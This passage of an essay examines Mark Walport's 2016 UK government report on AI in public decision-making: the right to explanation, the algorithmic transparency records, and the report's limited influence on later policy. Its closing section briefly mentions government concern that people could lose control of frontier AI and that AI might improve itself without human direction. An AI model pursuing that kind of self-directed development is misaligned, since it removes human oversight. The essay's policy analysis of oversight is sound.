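The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) called a "right to explanation" a key part of accountability. It said the government should, by default, publish explanations of algorithms that affect people's rights and liberties, and that these explanations should be good enough for "a reasonable person" to challenge the result. The committee accepted that this would be difficult in practice, and recommended combining explanation with as much transparency as possible.

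The Royal Statistical Society wanted the UK to develop a right to explanation when it adopted the GDPR, but quoted Wachter and colleagues, who doubted that the right existed in law and that it was feasible. Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* reported that the government's response to the committee in September 2018 indicated no plans for legally binding measures to let citizens challenge algorithmic decisions. The right to contest automated decisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 does not cover decisions in which an official really considered the case but gave too much weight to a bad score.

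Defenders of Walport's position can reply that there may be no honest explanation of a complex model that anyone could use. *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, proposed matching the remedy to the algorithm. If an important decision relies on a fairly simple algorithm, the organisation might explain it. If the algorithm is complex, regulators might require measures of confidence, proof of procedural regularity or an analysis of errors.

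This is sensible, but it offers the least explanation to people facing important decisions from the most complicated systems. Proof that the program followed its rule would be little comfort to the woman with the double-counted wages. She needs to see the data about her and have someone decide again, and neither requires explaining the model's inner workings. Walport's conditions for trust leave room for this, which narrows the disagreement. He doubted the value of explaining single decisions, but he wanted people to be able to challenge them.

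### Public trust and the Warnock model

Walport thought that trust in a complex technology could come from consistent outcomes, clear accountability and "straightforward routes of challenge". He set out five minimum conditions for keeping that trust: the harmful effects of AI are correctly identified, formal structures for citizens' complaints work as intended, there is appropriate redress, accountability is clear, and the benefits to society are clearly communicated.

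Identifying the harms is the hardest requirement to meet because, as he admits, sometimes nobody can tell that a system has failed. Communicating the benefits is closer to persuasion than to a safeguard, so it is a little odd as a minimum requirement.

Walport believed that trust was built mainly through public dialogue, and pointed to an often-cited model, the committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock that examined in-vitro fertilisation and embryo research in the early 1980s. Its 1984 report led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects the clinics and laboratories that do this work. He said the review gave the public's moral views a central place, and the authority kept public acceptance while allowing research to continue. He wanted a similar debate on how to treat different kinds of mistake, how to understand decisions based on probabilities,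 and how far to trust decisions that people make without AI or against its advice.

The comparison with embryo research works better for the dialogue than for the regulator. Embryo research happens in a limited number of identifiable places, so a regulator can withhold their licences, but no single authority could license all machine learning, which on Walport's broad definition runs in spam filters as well as visa offices. A body on the Warnock model might suit one contested use, such as police facial recognition. It would also be stronger than any of the six measures on Walport's list, none of which was a regulator with the power to forbid a use of AI.

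### From a list of algorithms to public records

Dialogue and challenge are of little use if people don't know where government is using AI. Walport wrote that departments would "need to be transparent" about AI's role in their decisions, but he didn't propose a way to ensure that they were.

In May 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the government to publish and maintain a list of algorithms with significant impacts in central government, including planned projects, and to appoint a ministerial champion to oversee them. UKAuthority reported that the government neither accepted nor rejected the list in its reply that September. The government cited its Data Ethics Framework, which encouraged public bodies to work "in the open where possible", and promised to set out plans for transparency in a National Data Strategy. In February 2020 Lord Stunell told the Lords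 that his committee, the Law Society and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had all found it difficult to find out how much AI the public sector was using.

In November 2021 the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for public bodies to describe a tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions. The standard was voluntary until 6 February 2024, when the government made it mandatory for departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (UK government, 2024) applies the requirement to all ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and to arm's-length bodies (public agencies that ministers do not run directly) that provide front-line services or routinely deal with the public. The requirement applied first to seventeen departments, including HM Revenue and Customs. The standard is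 only recommended for the rest of the public sector, so a police force such as Durham's could use a custody tool without publishing a record.

From the pilot stage onwards, a covered body must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. This includes programs that only score or sort cases for an official, which is important because departments often say that a human makes the final decision.

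The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act and closely match Walport's worries about security, commercial secrets and people gaming the system. Departments should usually give a vaguer description instead of withholding the whole record, though they may publish nothing if even the tool's existence is secret. Under the policy, departments should avoid applying the commercial exemption too broadly, and companies that sell tools to government should accept this degree of openness.

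Publication was slow at first, with just 33 records by January 2025, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. That month Sarah Munby, the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told MPs there was "more to do on transparency", Computer Weekly reported. In March the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) found that DSIT's progress was slow and too few departments were reporting. The committee, which examines public spending, asked for an update within six months on departments' compliance and what DSIT was doing about the gaps.

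The number of published records then rose. A ministerial answer of 14 July, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), gave the total as over 70. Another, which Parallel Parliament dates to 28 November, gave it as "over 36", presumably an old figure. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The article also reports that the government met its end-of-2025 target of publishing records for every tool within the rules that departments had identified by March that year.

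That is real progress, and close to the list that MPs wanted in 2018. But the target did not cover departments' arm's-length bodies or tools that departments had failed to identify. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, still found public-sector AI "opaque, unaccountable and for the benefit of Big Tech", according to Telecompaper's *ORG warns of "unaccountable" public sector AI deployment in UK*.

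Each record describes a tool in general, so a person refused a benefit can learn that a scoring program exists but not whether it scored their claim, or which version did. Walport expected government to use AI to gather evidence and help write advice for policy-makers, but the rules leave out much of this work. A department needs a record for a program that summarises public replies to a consultation, but generally not for a statistical model that informs broad policy or a chatbot that a civil servant uses to summarise the meeting where officials decide what to recommend.

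## How much did it influence later UK policy on AI?

Several later UK policies resemble Walport's ideas, but he had taken many of those ideas from other people, who went on promoting them. Citations are better evidence of his influence than these similarities. The known citations suggest that officials and advisers mostly used his explanation of AI and his account of its economic benefits, and used his thoughts on accountability less.

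### Who used the report

The Information Commissioner's Office drew on the report early, in a 2017 paper on big data that called it "a handy introduction" and adopted its definition of AI. The definition was not binding, because the regulator presented the paper as a contribution to discussion and "not as a guidance document or a code of practice". It had published an earlier version of the paper in 2014, so its interest in the subject predated the report. Later chapters of the 2017 version cover consent, anonymisation and algorithmic transparency. Walport had raised all three, but a data protection regulator would have covered them anyway.

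The largest known borrowing from the report is in *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, an independent review by the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti, published in October 2017. Under the question "What can AI do?", the review reproduced, with attribution, most of Walport's productivity chapter, which gave a short, official account of what AI was good for.

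Hall and Pesenti's 18 recommendations owe much less to Walport. They wanted more PhD places, an AI Council to bring industry and government together, and "data trusts", which are arrangements for organisations to share data fairly. Walport had also wanted governance to allow "appropriate access to the data" that AI needs, but he did not say how. Hall and Pesenti would probably have come to the problem of data access without him, because they were asked to expand an industry that depends on data.

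Walport had doubted that it was worth trying to understand individual decisions, but Hall and Pesenti recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining decisions made by AI. The two bodies published guidance on how to do so in May 2020. This guidance on accountability can therefore be traced clearly to Hall and Pesenti's review, but it takes a different approach from Walport's.

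The November 2017 budget set aside £75 million for the main recommendations of the Hall-Pesenti review. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, the government's formal response to the review, was "worth almost £1 billion", of which £603 million was newly allocated. It would be an overstatement to credit Walport's report with any of this, because Hall and Pesenti could have written their own introduction to AI, and their headline estimate, that AI could add £630 billion to the UK economy by 2035, came from the consultancy Accenture.

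The government did set up the AI Council. In its 2018 reply to a House of Lords inquiry, it gave the council a share of the work on data trusts, alongside a new Office for AI and the future Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The AI Council's *AI Roadmap* later called for a national strategy to set priorities and a timetable. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* followed in September 2021, with a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". One can trace a path from Walport's productivity chapter to this strategy, through the review, the Sector Deal and the council. But the idea they share is that AI would make Britain richer, and Matt Hancock already believed that when he wrote the foreword in 2016.

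Researchers at the House of Commons Library also cite the report in a briefing for MPs. This suggests they found it a convenient reference, but not that any MP changed a vote or a policy because of it.

### The question Walport handed on

Walport did not choose a form of governance. He thought the right one was "not self-evident" and that people should settle what needed doing before discussing how to do it. He expected a joint study by the Royal Society and the British Academy to give "the clearest indication of the right way forward on ethics and governance", according to the Government Office for Science report.

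The government took the same position in January 2017. MPs had asked for a standing commission on AI, and ministers replied that the two academies were already working on the question. Officials may have taken this answer from Walport's paper, but they could easily have reached it without him, because the academies' study was under way before he published and Hancock had welcomed it in the foreword.

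The academies published *Data management and use* in June 2017. They proposed human flourishing as the overarching aim of data governance and recommended a new body to look after the whole field. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found in 2018 that the study covered important principles of data protection but "did not tackle algorithms more generally".

This seems a little harsh, because the academies had at least said what kind of institution they wanted. But it is fair about the questions Walport had left open, because a general principle about human flourishing does not help a judge with them. He had asked whether a court should compare a program with a reasonable professional, and how anyone could get redress for an error that nobody could detect.

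The Royal Society's review of machine learning, published in April 2017, came closer to later policy than Walport's paper did. It advised against setting up governance for machine learning as such and preferred dealing with problems sector by sector. The government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, took much the same view and left AI regulation to existing regulators. Walport's paper had itself drawn on one of the Royal Society's evidence sessions.

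### Did it lead to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation?

In November 2017, a year after Walport's paper, the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with £9 million to review how the country governed data and AI and to advise ministers. The timing suggests a link but does not prove that the paper led to the Centre.

The idea is older than the paper, though. MPs proposed a Council of Data Ethics in February 2016, and the government agreed to set one up, saying it would "address key ethical challenges for data science" in all sectors. The government's reply appeared in the parliamentary session that ended in May 2016, so ministers had accepted the principle about six months before Walport published. He credited the MPs' proposal in a footnote to his suggestion of ethical review boards.

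The government was then slow to act. It agreed to a council in one reply, then in the next pointed to a study by somebody else, a record the committee later described as "false starts". In May 2017 the Conservative election manifesto promised a Data Use and Ethics Commission. The academies recommended their new body in June, and the Centre followed in November. The manifesto and the academies' study are closer to the Centre in date and content than Walport's paper is. His review boards would have judged particular uses of AI, such as a hospital's diagnostic program, whereas the Centre was to advise on the whole system of rules.

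The best argument for some influence is that Walport's paper may have helped keep Hancock's attention on AI. He was still the digital minister when the government announced the Centre, and from January 2018 he ran the department that set it up. This influence is plausible, but nobody can measure it, and the paper would still only have added support for an existing plan.

The Centre did not become the permanent institution MPs had hoped for. Ministers planned to give it a basis in law, and the committee wanted it to report to Parliament every year. The government never passed the legislation, and in February 2024 it renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A unit like this can give good advice, but it is badly placed to criticise the ministers it works for.

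### What became of the six measures

In 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined four of the six measures on Walport's list (codes, audit, certification and ethics boards) and asked the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise which to prioritise. The committee's chapter on accountability relies on witnesses and other publications and does not cite his paper.

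The witnesses gave more practical detail than he had. The Centre for Intelligent Sensing, a university research group, suggested auditing a system by giving it data about fictitious people and changing their characteristics to see what happens. An auditor could, for example, send a lender two loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. If the answers differ, the auditor has found a problem without needing to read the code.

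Such a test can go out of date. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications warned that a program that keeps learning may not stay unbiased. The committee also recalled Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's internet searches. Its estimates closely matched official figures at first but became less accurate when news coverage led healthy people to search for flu, so an auditor who had approved it in its first year would have needed to check it again.

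In 2021 the Centre published a plan for an "AI assurance" industry, meaning firms that test systems and report on whether people can trust them. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) set out steps towards professional certification for these testers. Walport's list included certification for people who *create* algorithms. Certifying testers is probably more practical, since there are fewer of them, but it does not stop careless programmers from working. Professional bodies also offer voluntary certification to data scientists.

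The Cabinet Office published its Data Science Ethical Framework for government analysts in May 2016, before Walport's paper, so the paper cannot have led to it. Walport praised the framework as a first version of a code of practice. The government replaced it with the Data Ethics Framework in 2018 and added an *AI Playbook* for officials in February 2025. The playbook's ten principles include meaningful human control "at the right stages", a more careful phrase than Walport's promise that there would always be a human in the loop.

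The committee's witnesses disagreed about liability. Pavel Klimov of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, was wary of strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even if they were not at fault. He was concerned that it could make innocent users of a program liable. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had told the Lords that designers, manufacturers, owners and operators should be held responsible for AI as they are for cars.

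Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to work out whether the software failed. This looks much like Walport's suggestion that insurance might become a condition of using AI in sensitive areas, but the government had already consulted on insurance for driverless cars in July 2016, four months before his paper came out.

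The same arrangement would be hard to copy for a benefits decision, where the claimant may not know there was an error. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025 that covered gaps in liability. Its programme of work, announced that September, includes product liability and automated decisions by public bodies.

Ethics boards have spread piecemeal. In 2019, West Midlands Police and the local police and crime commissioner set up a committee to examine the force's data science projects and publish its advice. This is close to Walport's idea, but the committee can only advise, and it doesn't protect people in other parts of the country.

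The idea of an AI ombudsman has made the least visible progress. People can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office about the use of their data, or to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman about poor administration by a department. Neither specialises in AI, and complaints to the existing ombudsman about departments have long had to go through an MP.

| Measure on Walport's list | Nearest equivalent | Documented origin |
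|---|---|---|
| Certification for creators of algorithms | Voluntary certification for data scientists; planned certification for AI testers | Professional bodies; the 2025 assurance roadmap |
| Code of conduct | Data Ethics Framework and *AI Playbook*, for officials | Data Science Ethical Framework, May 2016 |
| Clarity on liability | Insurer pays first for self-driving cars | Government consultation, July 2016 |
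| Ombudsman | General complaints bodies | Bodies that existed before the report |
| Ethical review boards | Local committees, such as the one in the West Midlands | Local police bodies |
| Agreed approach to audit | AI assurance, mostly voluntary | The Centre's 2021 plan |

Walport's paper is not among these origins. Officials may well have read his list and found it useful, but the ideas were widely shared by then.

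It is also hard to tell how much the report influenced the 2023 white paper. The white paper gave regulators five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress", meaning that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. Three of these are close to Walport's conditions for public trust. However, the government said it had built on principles that the OECD published in 2019, and by 2023 lists of AI principles usually included accountability.

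### From risk scores to frontier AI

In 2023 the Government Office for Science published another paper on AI, *Future risks of frontier AI*, which covered different concerns from the 2016 report. It draws on research and interviews with experts between April and September of that year. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The government published the paper shortly before hosting the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Like the 2016 report, the paper was not a statement of government policy.

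Walport had left out general-purpose AI. His successors considered what such systems might do by 2030 in the hands of criminals, or if people lost control of them. They found too little evidence to rule out a threat to human existence, although many experts considered it very unlikely. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Huw Price had asked MPs in 2016 to take long-term risks seriously, and by 2023 government scientists were doing so. This was surely because the models had progressed rapidly, and it would be odd to credit a report that had omitted the subject.

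The Government Office for Science had also changed its method. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes five possible futures, because nobody knew how capable or safe the best models would be, who would own them, how people would use them or what the international situation would look like. The scenarios range from advanced systems that are hard to predict to AI that disappoints investors. Policy-makers can test a proposal against each one. For example, a plan to inspect every powerful model before its release might work if three large companies make them all, but it would fail if anyone could download a powerful model and alter it at home. Walport had asked for governance flexible enough to cope with more advanced AI, and testing a rule against these scenarios is one way to check whether it is.

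After the 2023 summit, the government created the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which is similar to the permanent body Price had wanted. It tests advanced models and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than the Government Office for Science.

By late 2026 the concern had reached the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee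 on AI.

Walport also considered oversight and independent checks, but he had in mind an official reviewing a program's advice on a case, whereas Burnham is concerned with whether people will continue to direct the development of AI. A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter (December 2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. For now, officials who use risk scores still work mainly under data protection, equality and administrative law.
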